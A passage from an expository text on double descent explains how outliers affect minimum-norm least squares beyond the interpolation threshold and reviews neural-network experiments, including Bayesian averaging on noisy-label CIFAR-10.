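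A single such error in a response can move the least-squares coefficients arbitrarily far. Even so, the test error showed a second descent, and with many more features than examples, minimum-norm least squares predicted better than several methods designed to resist outliers. A common algorithm for some of those methods starts from the least-squares fit and gives less weight to examples with large residuals. Past the threshold, if that fit reproduces every response, all residuals are zero and the algorithm leaves the fit unchanged.

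The exact variance formula shows that the damage from bad responses shrinks as the number of features grows beyond the number of examples. With p independent features and n examples, outliers whose squares add up to T raise the average excess risk by T/(p − n − 1). If five of 50 responses (10%) are off by 100, T is 50,000, which adds about 5,600 to the risk at 60 features, 250 at 250 features and 17 at 3,000 features.

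This doesn't mean the model has learned much. In one of the simulated settings, the 20 non-zero coefficients come from a standard Gaussian, so predicting zero has an excess risk of about 20. With 3,000 features, the fit misses about 19.7 of that 20, and the outliers raise its excess risk to about 37. The model can do better in Werner's second design, where all features share a common component that 50 examples are enough to detect.

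Errors in the inputs are less harmful past the threshold. Adding 100 to a tenth of an input's entries makes it about 32 times as long, so a very small change in the coefficients is enough to reproduce its response. That example therefore has almost no effect on the fit. Likewise, the high-variance examples in the scale mixture contributed little to the variance.

### Neural networks

The formulas apply directly to networks in which training changes only the output layer, because such a network is a linear regression on fixed features. Gerace and colleagues also apply the formulas to the "lazy regime", in which the weights of a very wide network move so little during training that its output is almost linear in the weights.

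Most networks learn their features, so the features depend on the training labels. Pesce and colleagues cite a result that, in networks with one hidden layer, Gaussian universality still holds after a few steps of training the hidden weights but fails after many.

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% of the labels replaced at random. The test loss peaked sharply near the width where the training loss first approached zero.

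They then approximated a Bayesian prediction, which averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their probability given the data. They added noise to gradient descent so that the weights kept moving among plausible settings, and averaged the predicted class probabilities over eight such runs. The averaged prediction had no pronounced peak. When all the labels were random, ordinary training at width 14 gave an average test loss of 8.66, compared with 2.30 for the Bayesian average. A model that gives all ten classes equal probability also has a loss of 2.30, the logarithm of 10.

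In linear regression, the Bayesian average is ridge regression with the best penalty, whose error has no peak either. In both cases, the peak comes from relying on a single model that has fitted the noise. However, the experiment only approximates the Bayesian average, and averaging ordinary networks works less well. With 20% random labels, the classification error still rose between widths 8 and 10 unless the average included about 32 networks.

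The linear theory also predicts the position and height of the peak, and no comparable theory exists for networks that learn their features. Cheng and Spiegel prove a four-term upper bound on the test loss, but it does not give the loss itself or predict the width at which the peak occurs. Their experiments suggest that the gap between the fitted model and the Bayesian average accounts for much of the peak. Predictions from mixture regression have also transferred only partly, as in the language-model experiment of Wu and colleagues.
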